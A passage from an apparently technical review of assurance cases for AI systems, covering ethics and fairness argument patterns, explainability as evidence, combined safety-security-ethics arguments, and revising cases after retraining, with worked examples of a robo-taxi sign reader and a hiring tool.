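- Goal: the use of {the tool} by {healthcare professionals} helps to advance {health equity}.
- Property claim: experts checked the training data for bias before the team built the model.
- Evidence: the experts' report, with a statement of what they found.
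- Warrant: the reason why this evidence supports the claim.

Early reflection can save a lot of work. If many local patients have poor working conditions, the team can check during planning whether the data cover this, and change its data collection if they don't. It can also look for diagnostic access bias. People who live far from a hospital get fewer tests, so their records understate how ill they are, and a model trained on those records may rank them too low. Burr and Leslie accept that abandoning the project may be the right conclusion.

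The idea of a warrant, which links evidence to a claim, comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A knock at the door supports the claim that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting them at about that time. Similarly, a test showing that a model satisfies some fairness constraint supports the claim "its outputs are fair" only if that constraint suits the hospital. Burr and Leslie suggest as a warrant that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint after deliberation. This is a good reason to consider the choice legitimate, though the group could still have overlooked patients who never appear in the records.

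One of their sample claims should be split in two. It states that the team consulted a panel to assess the data and ensure that bias was as small as possible. Minutes can prove that the panel met, but the team would need other evidence to show that the bias is small, such as a comparison of the hospital's records with a health survey of the neighbourhood.

Burr and Leslie expect "important limitations on the generalisability" of most argument patterns, because these patterns generalise from a handful of similar cases. Respect for autonomy, for instance, requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that assesses people with mental illness. Burr and Leslie would prefer ethical patterns to emerge from finished assurance cases that turn out to share a structure, or from deliberation with stakeholders.

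Few finished ethics cases exist to generalise from, so patterns have to be developed through deliberation. The Alan Turing Institute, where Burr and Leslie worked, held workshops that informed a pattern for explainability. Some participants wanted transparency so that they could hold organisations to account, and others wanted it so that users could give informed consent. The institute framed the pattern broadly enough to cover both aims. Anyone who uses it will still need separate evidence for each, because an audit log that helps an investigator after the fact does not give patients the information they need before they consent.

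### What E-LENS derives from users' requirements

*E-LENS* describes both a method and a web platform. The method rests on user requirements, evidence, and validation by ethics experts or regulators. It has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders. There are seven groups, including suppliers, users, regulators and the general public.
2. Draw a model of what each group wants and whom it depends on to get it.
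3. Divide each goal into parts. Transparency, for example, consists of traceability, communication and explainability, and a system that fails any of them fails transparency.
4. Analyse how each part could go wrong, using System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use to find hazards.
5. Build the assurance case from the requirements that this analysis produces.

The fourth step does most of the work of turning a principle into something that people can check. One chain for explainability goes like this:

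| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | The system can't explain a choice in a way that all users understand |
| Hazard | An explanation is wrong |
| Unethical action | The system provides the wrong explanation |
| Possible causes | Wrong explanation method, wrong parameters, unsuitable data, missing documentation |
| Constraint | The system must not provide the wrong explanation |

Design recommendations then lead to four requirements. The system should display an explanation beside each decision, which the supplier can demonstrate. It should display how faithful the explanation is to the model, which an algorithm can evaluate. It should confirm that the data used in that evaluation resemble real inputs, which a tester can check from outside. Finally, it should document its methods. These requirements go into an assurance case meant to show that the system deals with every ethical hazard.

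A reviewer can use the chain to trace a number on the screen back to the loss it is meant to prevent. But the constraint becomes weaker along the chain. A system could show a wrong explanation, give it a faithfulness score of 0.1 out of 1, document everything and still meet all four requirements. Requiring a minimum score would fix this. The method lists low faithfulness as a hazard, but it describes the corresponding failure as users being dissatisfied with the faithfulness, which most users cannot judge.

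It is also unclear how much of the requirements came from users. *E-LENS* reports no interviews or surveys, and analysts could have derived its example requirements from the principle of transparency alone. It defines users as people who rely on the system to inform their decisions. For software that shortlists job applicants, the users are recruiters. The applicants would be part of the general public, which the second step leaves out of its model.

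In the case study, software for shortlisting applicants must be free of gender bias and transparent about its decisions. The supplier answers multiple-choice questions and writes short descriptions, for example of how it protects applicants' data. Algorithms assess the fairness of the data and the model, and the quality of the explanations. An ethics validator then accepts each answer or sends it back with comments. A regulator checks the result, and the platform produces a PDF report.

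*E-LENS* presents this as a demonstration of effectiveness, but does not report the number of applicants or validators, a fairness score, or an example of a requirement that the software failed. The study shows only what the platform does. A red answer can also turn green because the supplier either fixed the software or wrote a better answer, and a reader of the report would want to know which.

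### Fair enough to use

Hauer, Adler and Zweig (2021) also use hiring as their example in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, and involve more people in setting the requirements. They start with acceptance test-driven development, in which people describe how software should behave in example situations and turn the examples into tests. For fairness, they want lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of all the relevant groups to collect situations that someone might find unfair, choose the measures that would detect these situations from among about 20 in the literature, and set a threshold for each measure.

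The argument has roughly this shape:

- H1: The system is fair enough for {use}.
- H2: The team selected its fairness measures by a sound process. *Evidence: records of who took part, what they considered and why they chose as they did.*
- H3: The system passes the test for each measure. *Evidence: test results.*
- H4: The conditions behind the choice still hold. For example, nobody has published a new measure that the team should consider.

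In their example, "fair enough" means that the company runs little risk of a lawsuit. A company could keep that risk low by telling rejected applicants nothing, so applicants should check the context node before taking H1 as reassurance.

An overall score can hide mistakes about a small group, such as wheelchair users in the robo-taxi example, so Hauer and colleagues suggest one threshold for a realistic sample and another for a sample with equal numbers from each group. Another test changes the gender on real applications and checks whether the decisions change. This catches software that uses the gender field directly, but it can miss software that marks people down for a year of maternity leave, because the application still shows the leave after the swap.

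Hauer and colleagues present the method as a proposal and leave its suitability for ethical testing to industrial trials.

### Equal errors or equal trust

The team can't satisfy every measure at once. Hauer and colleagues note that fairness measures often conflict, and invented figures for a shortlisting system show why. Two groups of 1,000 people apply. Half of group A are suitable for the job, but only a fifth of group B are. The software is equally accurate for suitable people in both groups, and equally accurate for unsuitable people:

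| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and invited | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and invited | 50 | 80 |
| False negative rate (suitable people rejected) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (unsuitable people invited) | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive value (invited people who are suitable) | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |

An applicant could call this fair, since suitable people have the same chance of being invited to interview whichever group they belong to. But a manager sees that one in nine of the group A candidates who come to interview is unsuitable, compared with one in three from group B, and may start to distrust invitations to group B.

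The gap follows from the arithmetic. If p is the share of suitable people in a group, FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the predictive value, then

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − FNR) / FPR]

The right-hand side is 1 × 8 = 8 for group A and ¼ × 8 = 2 for group B. Equal error rates make the second bracket the same for both groups, so the predictive values can match only if the first bracket, which depends on the base rate p, is also the same. This holds unless the software never invites an unsuitable person or never invites a suitable one.

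The company could equalise predictive value by using a stricter cut-off for group B. Suppose the software then invites 80 suitable people and 10 unsuitable ones from that group. The predictive value is now 89% for both groups, but the software rejects 60% of group B's suitable applicants, compared with 20% of group A's. If the company instead invited equal numbers, 450 from each group, at least 250 of those from group B would be unsuitable, because the group has only 200 suitable members.

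The most important decision in a fairness argument is which of these measures to equalise. Besides the results for that measure, the argument needs a claim that it is the right one to equalise and a second claim that the resulting differences in the other measures are tolerable. For hiring, the false negative rate is probably the best choice, because suitable people who are rejected bear most of the harm. For software that selects people for fraud investigations, the case for the false positive rate is stronger. The hiring company could support the second claim by hiding the software's scores from interviewers and asking every candidate the same questions.

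If the company promises that the false negative rates differ by less than five percentage points, the test sample is also too small to prove it. With 500 suitable people in one group and 200 in the other, the measured difference is uncertain by about 6.6 points either way. The company would need about 500 suitable people from each group, and even that would be enough only if the measured difference were close to zero.

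A larger sample won't help if the labels are wrong. "Suitable" probably means that past managers rated similar people highly. Suppose they underrated group B, so that 100 of its 800 "unsuitable" applicants would have done well, and the software rejected 90 of them. The true false negative rate for group B is then 130 out of 300, or 43%, while the measured rate is still 20%. The argument therefore needs a claim that the labels are equally accurate for both groups, and the measured false negative rate can't be used as evidence for that claim.

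### A fairness argument about financial news

In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) tried a fairness argument on FinBERT, an existing model that classifies the tone of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors can use such ratings to decide where to invest. If a model misclassifies news from poorer countries, companies there could lose investment without anyone noticing why. The argument's goal is for the analysis to be fair to both the Global North and the Global South.

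Strategies based on group fairness and individual fairness connect the goal to eight property claims. Two are that the data include sources from both regions and a variety of viewpoints. Three are that the model's ratings are interpretable, that they are fair and accurate across regions, and that they come with confidence scores. The other three concern transparency reports, compliance with regulations, and engagement with analysts and regulators. Much of the evidence comes from documents that developers often write anyway, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance. A software tool logs new test results and copies them into these documents.

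FinBERT's developers had reported a score of 0.88, but Sabuncuoglu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.57 on a collection of Indian financial news, where guessing would give about 0.33. They found no significant difference between groups on three fairness measures: demographic parity (equal shares of positive results), equal opportunity (equal false negative rates) and equalised odds (equal false negative and false positive rates).

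These results are mixed. The claim about regions requires accuracy as well as fairness, and 0.57 is evidence against accuracy. A model can also pass all three group measures by performing equally badly for everyone in the test. But the fall from 0.88 doesn't prove a bias against India, because the two data sets may differ in style and labelling as well as in country. A better comparison would use Indian and European articles of the same kind, labelled by the same people.

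Sabuncuoglu and colleagues also examined one error. A report that car registrations had collapsed by 97% was labelled "negative", but FinBERT rated it positive with 100% confidence. They replaced "Europe" in the report with "Asia" and then "Africa", and the rating stayed positive. Deleting a sentence about 1.68 million expected new cars changed it to negative. They concluded that the problem was reliability, not fairness. That conclusion is reasonable for this article, but supporting the claim about regions would require making the same replacement in hundreds of articles.

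The claims about the data had the weakest support. The Indian collection lacked documentation of how representative it was, and a collection used for testing can't show that FinBERT's training data were diverse. Automatic logging won't supply this kind of evidence. Burr and Leslie had warned that automation might produce too many documents while developers stop engaging with the ethical questions.

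### The right explanation for the right person

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents an early pattern from the University of York. Its top claim is that {the ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}. Whoever writes the assurance case has to specify which kind of interpretability they mean. A transparent model is simple enough for a person to follow, while an explainable one needs a separate method to describe it afterwards, either as a whole or one decision at a time.

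Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral.

| Claim | In the eye-disease system |
|---|---|
| Right method: it explains the right thing and is faithful to the system | The two stages resemble the way clinicians reach a diagnosis |
| Right time | The map appears with every diagnosis |
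| Right setting | Clinicians can see it in the clinic |
| Right audience | It is for retinal clinicians |
| Right format | Tissue maps are already part of clinicians' work |

The evidence is the structure of the system and the map itself. Ward and Habli argue that the method is faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's own logic. This is true of the division into two stages, but both networks remain opaque. A clinician can spot a misplaced boundary by comparing the map with the scan, but can't find out why the diagnosis is wrong when the map is right. The case would be stronger with a test in which clinicians use the map to catch deliberately inserted errors, since the argument includes no measure of whether they understand the system better. Ward and Habli recommend presenting the pattern to practitioners as the next step.

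Burr and Leslie point out that this pattern treats interpretability as a means to safety. A patient may want an explanation for another reason, such as deciding whether to consent to treatment, and a tissue map is unlikely to help with that. The pattern can accommodate patients, but the explanation's method and format would have to change along with its audience.

### What an explanation is evidence for

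Developers can often get explanations of an opaque model from standard software, so they are tempting evidence. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, match types of explanation to the claims they can support:

| Explanation | Claim it can help with |
|---|---|
| Training examples that influenced the model most | The developers found and corrected bad labels |
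| Scores for how much each input contributed | The model relies on clinically sensible factors |
| The smallest change to an input that alters the answer | The model is robust |

Their case study is a system that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation, and they conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

Contribution scores are most useful for finding faults. If a ventilation model gives great weight to the patient's bed number, a doctor can see that something is wrong. Scores that look sensible are weaker evidence that the model is sound, because a model can use the right factors in the wrong way and the scores may not describe the model accurately.

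Researchers often measure an explanation's accuracy as fidelity, the share of cases in which a simple explanation gives the same answer as the model. An explanation with high fidelity can still leave out discrimination. Suppose a shortlisting model applies a reasonable rule to 970 of 1,000 applicants and rejects the other 30, who meet the rule, because they are women. An explanation that states only the reasonable rule has a fidelity of 97%, although it accounts for none of those 30 rejections.

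Ward and Habli cite research from 2019 that found three faults in explanations built for high fidelity. These explanations don't capture causes, they can change a lot when the input changes slightly, and several quite different ones can fit a model equally well. The last fault is a serious problem for a fairness case. If age and years of experience rise together in the data, one explanation can attribute a decision to experience and another can attribute it to age, although only the second suggests age discrimination.

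*E-LENS* proposes two checks on importance scores. Faithfulness is whether the inputs with high scores are the important ones, and monotonicity is whether adding more evidence for an answer makes the model more likely to give it. Direct experiments on the model are often easier to interpret. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues deleted the sentence about new cars and the rating changed, which showed that the rating of that article depended on the sentence, regardless of any importance scores. They warn that two popular scoring methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients, are hard to interpret because no standard approach exists, and treat both as starting points for investigation.

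The robustness score in the third row of the table, suggested by Jia and colleagues, is the distance to the nearest input for which the model gives a different answer. A model is harder to fool if that distance is large. But a search program reports only the nearest such input it finds, and a much closer one may exist. The score can therefore disprove a claim of robustness, but proving one requires formal verification.

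## Combining safety, security and ethics in one argument

Suppose a robo-taxi company has a safety case, a security case and an ethics case, and an assessor finds nothing wrong with any of them. The safety case assumes that every taxi runs the exact version of the sign reader that the verification team tested. The security case assumes that the company can replace the sign reader within days if somebody discovers a new attack. Retesting takes months, so the company can't satisfy both assumptions.

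Cases can also fail in combination because a measure that helps one property harms another. Suppose the stop-sign detector, which has to find signs in 95% of frames, finds them in 96%. To stop adversarial inputs, the security team adds a filter that discards images that look tampered with, but it also discards 2% of ordinary images at random. The taxi now detects signs in 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 94.1% of frames and fails its safety requirement. The security team's test report could be accurate and still omit this failure.

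In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) trace such conflicts partly to differences in how safety and security engineers think. Safety engineers tend to assume that operators mean well and that accidents come from random, unintentional failures, whereas security engineers assume intelligent opponents. Safety engineers also value openness, while security engineers can have legitimate reasons to hide information. A safety case that shows a regulator exactly what a system depends on would also be useful to an attacker. The two fields also have different criteria for accepting risk, as Menon and Vidalis point out, so one team may accept a remaining risk that the other does not.

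Johnson and Kelly find drawbacks in existing methods for analysing safety and security jointly. One method adds security prompts to a structured brainstorming session about hazards. It takes a lot of time and assumes that everyone in the room is competent for the task, and security teams are often too small to send someone to every meeting. Johnson and Kelly also reject a single score for both kinds of risk because it would discard information about uncertainty. In their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), the two teams work separately and exchange information at agreed points. Links between the teams' documents would show which hazards to reconsider when someone revises a vulnerability. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) builds on SSAF because engineers had little guidance on how to structure a joint argument.

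### Starting from the safety case

In 2018, researchers at the McMaster Centre for Software Certification in Canada published an assurance case for over-the-air software updates to cars that gave safety and security equal standing. The case helped them find a vulnerability in the implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates. But they came to doubt the equal treatment, because attackers can get round safety barriers that work well against accidents, and protecting those barriers might not require a general security analysis. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues therefore take an existing safety case and look for the places where malicious intent would invalidate it.

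Their example is a fast-food coffee cup, which they chose because it contains no software. The top claim is that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. One assumption is that the cup contains no toxic material, so the argument can concentrate on burns. That assumption may not hold if someone wants to poison customers.

At each level of the argument, the analyst marks every assumption, claim and piece of evidence that malice could affect, and adds the missing claims. The analyst then compares the wording of the old and new claims and merges them where possible. For the storage of cups before use, the claims change like this:

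| Original safety claim | Added for malicious intent | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Storage protects the cup from moisture, pressure and toxic substances | Access to storage is restricted and monitored | Packages of cups are in restricted, monitored storage, where neither accident nor malice can harm the cups |
| (none) | People with access have passed vetting | The same, with periodic re-evaluation |
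| Each package carries storage instructions | Packages are protected from tampering | Nobody can remove or alter the instructions without leaving a trace |
| Someone checks the storage every week and records the check | (none) | At least two people check every week for damage and tampering, and a permanent record names them |

Merging the claims depended on a small change of wording. The safety claims were about the cup, while a security claim was about packages of cups. Once they all referred to packages, one claim could often cover both accidents and malicious acts. Bandur and colleagues warn that leaving the new claims next to the old ones creates silos, duplicates work and makes interactions harder to notice.

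The same exercise on the AMLAS robustness table would pick out the row for damage to the sign. Random examples of minor damage are a reasonable test for wear and tear. An attacker's sticker also counts as minor damage, but the attacker chose it because the sign reader fails on it every time. The revised claim would have to cover deliberately designed damage, and the evidence would have to include serious attempts to fool the sign reader.

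This method finds only attacks that matter for safety. Stealing the taxi company's records of passengers' journeys may never endanger anyone's life, so an analyst working from the nodes of the safety case would not find that threat. Bandur and colleagues say the method is not a full security analysis, and warn that analysing interactions between safety and security may require work outside the assurance case. Their own merged claims have a side effect of this sort, because the permanent record of who checked the storage makes the staff easier to monitor and no claim covers the staff's privacy.

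### Modules for the overlaps

*Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) gives safety, security and any other property each its own GSN module, which is a self-contained part of an argument that other parts can refer to. An "interplay" module covers each combination of properties that matters. Whoever writes an interplay module has to show that someone looked for dependencies between the properties and turned the ones they found into requirements.

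They try this on a positioning unit for a motorway autopilot. The relevant nodes are:

- Safety goal: the automated driving mode can be activated only on certified roads.
- Security goal: the position data are protected against spoofing, so that the safety goal holds.
- A link from the safety goal to the security goal, which shows that the first depends on the second.

The drone case from the Toulouse thesis did not link its requirements about false inputs to GPS spoofing. Warg and Skoglund repeat this kind of link at each level of the design, from the whole function down to hardware and software, so the engineers who build the positioning unit see it too.

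The link between the safety goal and the security goal uses GSN's hollow-headed context arrow. A reader who knows only the arrow's standard meaning could mistake the security goal for background information and not realise that the safety goal fails without it.

Their patterns also cover parts that a supplier designed without knowing which car would use them. The supplier writes a case for an assumed setting, and the carmaker adds a "contract" module to argue that the real setting matches it. A company that bought its sign reader could use the contract to show that a reader trained on German roads suits British ones.

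The number of interplay modules grows quickly as properties are added. Two properties form only one pair, but five form ten, and sometimes three properties conflict at once. Warg and Skoglund acknowledge that the arguments can become unwieldy, and they want software to search for unfinished nodes and missing evidence. Such software could find an empty interplay module but not a dependency that nobody had entered.

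### Safety within an ethics argument

The BIG argument from York puts more of the subject into one structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and it has four parts:

| Part | What it covers | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Safety alongside other principles, and the trade-offs between them | PRAISE |
| AI system safety | Hazards of the whole system, and controls such as backups, monitoring and human oversight | SACE |
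| Model with a specific purpose | Its data, safety requirements and metrics | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, evaluations and attempts to break the model | Early templates for frontier models |

For the robo-taxi, AMLAS would supply the argument that the sign reader meets its requirements. The system safety argument would combine that result with evidence about the brakes, the map and the remote operator. The remaining risk would go into the PRAISE argument about harm, and from there into the argument about whether benefits and risks are fairly shared. An assessor could therefore trace a pedestrian's objection down to the recall of a neural network.

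Habli and colleagues give a medical example of why these links matter. A system that recommends treatment for sepsis might suggest giving a patient with high blood pressure a drug that raises it further. Clinicians see this as a risk, and developers can train the model to avoid it by penalising the recommendation. In an integrated argument, an assessor can check that the penalty corresponds to the clinical risk.

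The structure also separates claims that people often conflate. Developers may describe "enabling a non-expert to develop a biological weapon" as a capability of a model, but Habli and colleagues point out that the harm also requires a person with hostile intentions, the necessary resources and access to the model. Claims about the model's knowledge belong in the part on general-purpose models, while claims about filters and access belong in the system argument.

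Security has no part of its own in BIG. Porter and colleagues place it under non-maleficence in PRAISE, along with safety and privacy, and attempts to break a model appear as evidence in the part on general-purpose models. A robo-taxi company would still need a place in its argument to address poisoned images and stickers. It would also need to address the conflict between security and transparency, which Porter and colleagues mention in a footnote. For example, telling residents exactly when a taxi will stop gives attackers the same information. An interplay module like Warg and Skoglund's could fill this gap.

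### A security fix that can't wait

Say the company's taxis pass 100,000 stop signs a day, and the company claims in its safety case that the sign reader misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, or 10 a day. Somebody designs a sticker that makes the sign reader miss any stop sign it is stuck to. Vandals copy it, and the taxis begin to miss 200 signs a day. The company retrains the sign reader over a weekend, and the new version recognises the signs with stickers, but nobody knows yet whether it has become worse at ordinary signs.

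To support the original claim with 95% confidence, the company has to test the new reader on 29,956 independent signs without a miss. At 300 signs a day, that takes 100 days, and the old reader would miss about 20,000 signs in the meantime. Johnson and Kelly describe the general problem that several major security patches can come out in less time than it takes to repeat the analyses.

Releasing the new reader immediately would also be reckless. These are the failure rates that the tests could rule out with 95% confidence if the reader made no mistakes:

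| Days of testing | Signs tested | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Missed signs per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 200 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

After one day, the new reader could still be five times worse than the old reader under attack. After five days, the company can be fairly confident that it is no worse. A sensible plan would be to make the taxis slow down at every mapped junction for five days, release the new reader if it passes, and continue testing for the other 95 days. (This treats all missed signs as equally dangerous, which is doubtful if the vandals choose busy junctions.)

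In Warg and Skoglund's patterns, this conflict belongs in the interplay module for safety and security. They illustrate the need for such modules with over-the-air updates, which may have to fix security holes after a car is on sale without making it unsafe. A goal in the module could be that security updates leave the safety goals satisfied. This goal would remain unsupported until day 100, which would be accurate but would not help the company decide what to do on day five.

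In BIG, the plan would affect several parts of the argument. The AMLAS claim about the new reader would have to be weakened to 1 in 500 for the time being, and the slower driving would become a control in the system safety argument. The trade-off itself belongs in the last step of PRAISE's justice argument, which Porter and colleagues label JG5. The entry might look like this:

- JG5: Affected groups agree that the distribution of benefits and risks is acceptable while testing continues.
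- Context: The old reader misses 200 signs a day under attack.
- Assumption: The vandals keep using the same sticker.
- Evidence: 1,500 tests without a miss, and a record of who agreed and on what conditions.

Representatives of the passengers, pedestrians and other affected groups have to agree, together with a team of specialists. Habli and colleagues allow regulators to represent affected people. The company's engineers can supply the numbers, but they can't accept the risk on a pedestrian's behalf. Nobody could organise this deliberation in five days, so the company should ask for agreement in advance to a rule for emergencies, which could set a minimum number of tests and a speed limit until they are complete.

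A company that builds on someone else's language model may not have this choice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the model's owner can change it without notice. The company would then be writing JG5 after the new version was in use.

### A fairness audit that needs private data

Dora, the telephone assistant for cataract patients, has an overall detection rate of 94%, but the rate might be lower for patients from ethnic minorities. To find out, the hospital has to match the results of Dora's calls to patients' ethnicity, which some patients would rather keep private.

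Assume that 10% of patients belong to the minority and that 10% of patients in every group turn out to need a clinician. The hospital wants about 100 minority patients who needed a clinician, which would probably be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 84% from one of 94%. To find them, it needs the results of 10,000 calls. Recording the ethnicity of everyone it called would create 10,000 sensitive records. But the detection rate depends only on patients who needed a clinician, so the hospital could wait until later examinations identified those 1,000 patients and ask only them for their ethnicity. This smaller audit would create a tenth as many records, but it couldn't show whether Dora flags too many healthy people from the minority.

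PRAISE puts both privacy and non-discrimination under non-maleficence. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that people usually see discrimination as a matter of justice, but they find it more practical to list it among the harms first and return to fairness later. The table of remaining risks would then have two entries for patients, one for missed complications in the minority and one for exposure of patients' data. The hospital should split the patients into groups in this table, because all 1,000 would bear the privacy risk, while the minority would get most of the benefit if the audit found a fault.

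In the justice argument, the hospital can claim that the other 900 patients don't bear *only* risk from the audit, because they also benefit from Dora's calls. Skipping the audit could entrench an existing inequality, which counts in favour of doing it. The final decision is again recorded at JG5, and the people who must accept it include representatives of both groups of patients. The team should include someone who knows data-protection law, because the law limits what the representatives can agree to.

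Their agreement wouldn't show that each patient consents, which is a separate claim in the argument about autonomy. If patients can refuse, those who expect discrimination may be the most likely to do so, and the audit could miss the people it was meant to protect. The hospital would have to record this as a weakness in the evidence about fairness, and the representatives might accept it for the sake of privacy.

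### What the methods can settle

The McMaster method can remove a conflict when one measure serves both purposes, as restricted storage does for the coffee cups. But rewording can't reconcile "release the fix today" with "test it for 100 days". Warg and Skoglund say their work covers recording dependencies, not handling trade-offs. A team using their patterns could record that the security filter affects the detector's safety requirement, if it looked for that dependency, but would need another method to decide whether to keep the filter.

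BIG goes further because it inherits PRAISE's rule against problematic role combinations, and that rule can stop a project. Like PRAISE, BIG has no way to break a deadlock, so if pedestrians want 30 days of testing and passengers want five, JG5 stays unsupported.

Both worked conflicts became easier because somebody changed the plan, in one case by testing for five days and in the other by asking fewer patients. Neither idea came from a diagram, but a combined argument can get the security engineer, the safety engineer and the patients' representative to work on the same node early enough to look for such changes. This is probably its main practical benefit.

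The evidence for that benefit is thin. Warg and Skoglund publish only fragments of the argument for their positioning unit, which they demonstrated on model cars. Bandur and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with methods that treat safety and security as equals. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, John McDermid, a co-author of BIG, calls the approach applicable to shipping, cars and healthcare, which describes its possible uses. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that narrowly focused studies can provide stronger and more detailed evidence. Researchers could test the broader methods by planting conflicts like the 2% filter in both separate and combined cases and counting how many the assessors find.

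## Revising the argument when the model, the threats or the rules change

The robo-taxi company retrained its sign reader over a weekend because vandals had found a sticker that defeats it. Testing the new reader on ordinary signs takes 100 days. Much of the company's assurance case is about the old reader, so the company also has to identify those parts.

Engineers do this with change impact analysis, which has four steps:

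1. For each piece of evidence, record the exact versions of whatever it is about, such as the model, the images and the car's computer.
2. When one of these changes, follow the links from it and mark every piece of evidence and every claim they reach as suspect.
3. Decide for each suspect item whether it still holds, and write down why.
4. Repeat the work behind the items that no longer hold, and link the results to the new versions.

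A new model weakens the test reports at the bottom of the argument, which casts doubt on the claims that rest on them. If a new law changes a claim or a context box near the top, the evidence underneath may support the wrong claim.

### What one retraining invalidates

Say the company added 2,000 photographs of signs with stickers to its training data. A small version of its argument might come out of the analysis like this:

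| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1: The safety requirements are right | Hazard analysis | The car and its roads | Add stickers, keep the rest |
| K2: The training data suit the roads | Checks of labels and coverage | The images | Check the 2,000 new images and the new balance |
| K3: The reader meets its requirements | Test report | The weights | Repeat |
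| K4: Light fog doesn't cause mistakes | Proofs for sample images | The weights | Repeat |
| K5: The reader works on the car's computer | Integration tests | The weights, the hardware | Repeat |
| K6: The monitor notices unfamiliar images | Alarm tests | The weights, the alarm threshold | Choose a new threshold, then repeat |

When a model is retrained, all evidence that depends on its weights must be discarded. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, a set of templates from Australia's national science agency, and say that changes such as retraining invalidate static evidence. That is too strong for K1 and K2, since a correct label on an old photograph is still correct.

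K6 is easy to overlook because nobody changed the monitor itself. But a monitor like the one in *SEVI* relies on the network's internal features, and retraining changes those features. A distance from the training data that once marked an input as unfamiliar may now be normal.

An ordinary software fix usually invalidates less evidence than retraining does. If an engineer corrects the infusion pump's air alarm, traceability records show which requirements and tests apply to the corrected lines. If the dose limit is in a separate module, most of the evidence for it still holds, although a careful team would rerun the automated tests. A neural network has no separate module for stop signs, so training it on stickers can change any of its weights, including those it uses to read speed limits.

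A new model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make some that the old one didn't. Suppose the old sign reader misread 200 of 10,000 test signs and the new one misreads 150, including 90 that the old one also got wrong. The new reader has corrected 110 mistakes and made 60 new ones. If the new mistakes are mostly on stop signs at busy junctions and the corrected ones were minor, the company has made its taxis more dangerous.

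Repeated retraining also gives bad models more chances to pass. A sign reader that misses 1% of signs has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 test images without a miss. If the company submits ten such readers, each tested on fresh images, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the old images can be worse, because developers who know which images the last version misread can tune the next version to them. A retrained model may therefore need new test images as well as a new test.

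The sticker made claim K3 false before anyone retrained the reader, although the test report supporting it was still accurate about what the testers did. For language models, the ontology of attacks is a quick way to find claims that have become false in this way.

### Claims that follow the monitoring data

A dynamic safety case uses data from the system in operation to help decide whether a claim still holds. Lee and colleagues credit Cârlan and colleagues with linking claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. Three things can reopen a claim: an event such as a new software version or a reported crash, an indicator that crosses its threshold, or a scheduled date.

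Finding a usable indicator can be hard. A taxi can't count all the stop signs it misses, but it can count the mapped signs that its sign reader failed to report. This count wrongly includes signs that the council has removed and leaves out missed signs that were never on the map. Still, a sudden rise would be a good reason to investigate.

Suppose the taxis miss 10 mapped signs on an average day, which is the most that the safety case allows. If misses occur independently, the count varies from day to day as a Poisson distribution, and two possible thresholds perform like this:

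| Daily misses that set off the alarm | False alarms while the average is still 10 | Average wait if it rises to 15 | Average wait if it rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | One every 12 days | 1.9 days | 1.1 days |
| 20 or more | One every 290 days | 8 days | 1.9 days |

The higher threshold detects a doubling nearly as quickly, but it lets a smaller deterioration go on for about a week, which means about 40 extra missed signs. The lower one would interrupt the staff so often that they might start to ignore it. An alarm has to lead to action to protect anyone, not just change the colour of a box in the diagram. The company could use both thresholds, with the lower alarm prompting an engineer to look at the images and the higher one making the taxis slow down at every mapped junction.

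The main danger is updating the argument too late. If misses double and the company reviews the claim only once a year, the taxis could miss 3,650 extra signs before anyone acts. Crash statistics arrive even later. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on self-driving vehicles, describes collision figures as a lagging metric because the minister won't yet know them when authorising a vehicle.

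A dynamic case can also go wrong by adapting too easily. If the average rises to 12 misses a day, software could change the claim to "no more than 12", and the diagram would no longer show a problem. Software can safely mark a claim as doubtful by itself, but people should decide whether to accept a weaker one. Lee and colleagues list more practical obstacles, including the volume of data, the difficulty of updating argument structures automatically and the lack of common standards.

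### The 2026 templates

Lee and colleagues based their templates on a review of 112 studies. They use the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and sort claims into three broad types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is acceptably safe, or at least as safe as something else. A constraint-based claim is that the system is safe within certain limits, such as daylight and mapped roads. A capability-based claim relies on what the system cannot or will not do, for example because it has no access to the internet.

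They then distinguish arguments by how they connect the evidence to the claim:

| Type of argument | Reasoning | Possible use for the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several safeguards together meet the criteria | The map and the monitor back up the reader |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than an accepted alternative | The new reader misses no more signs than the old one |
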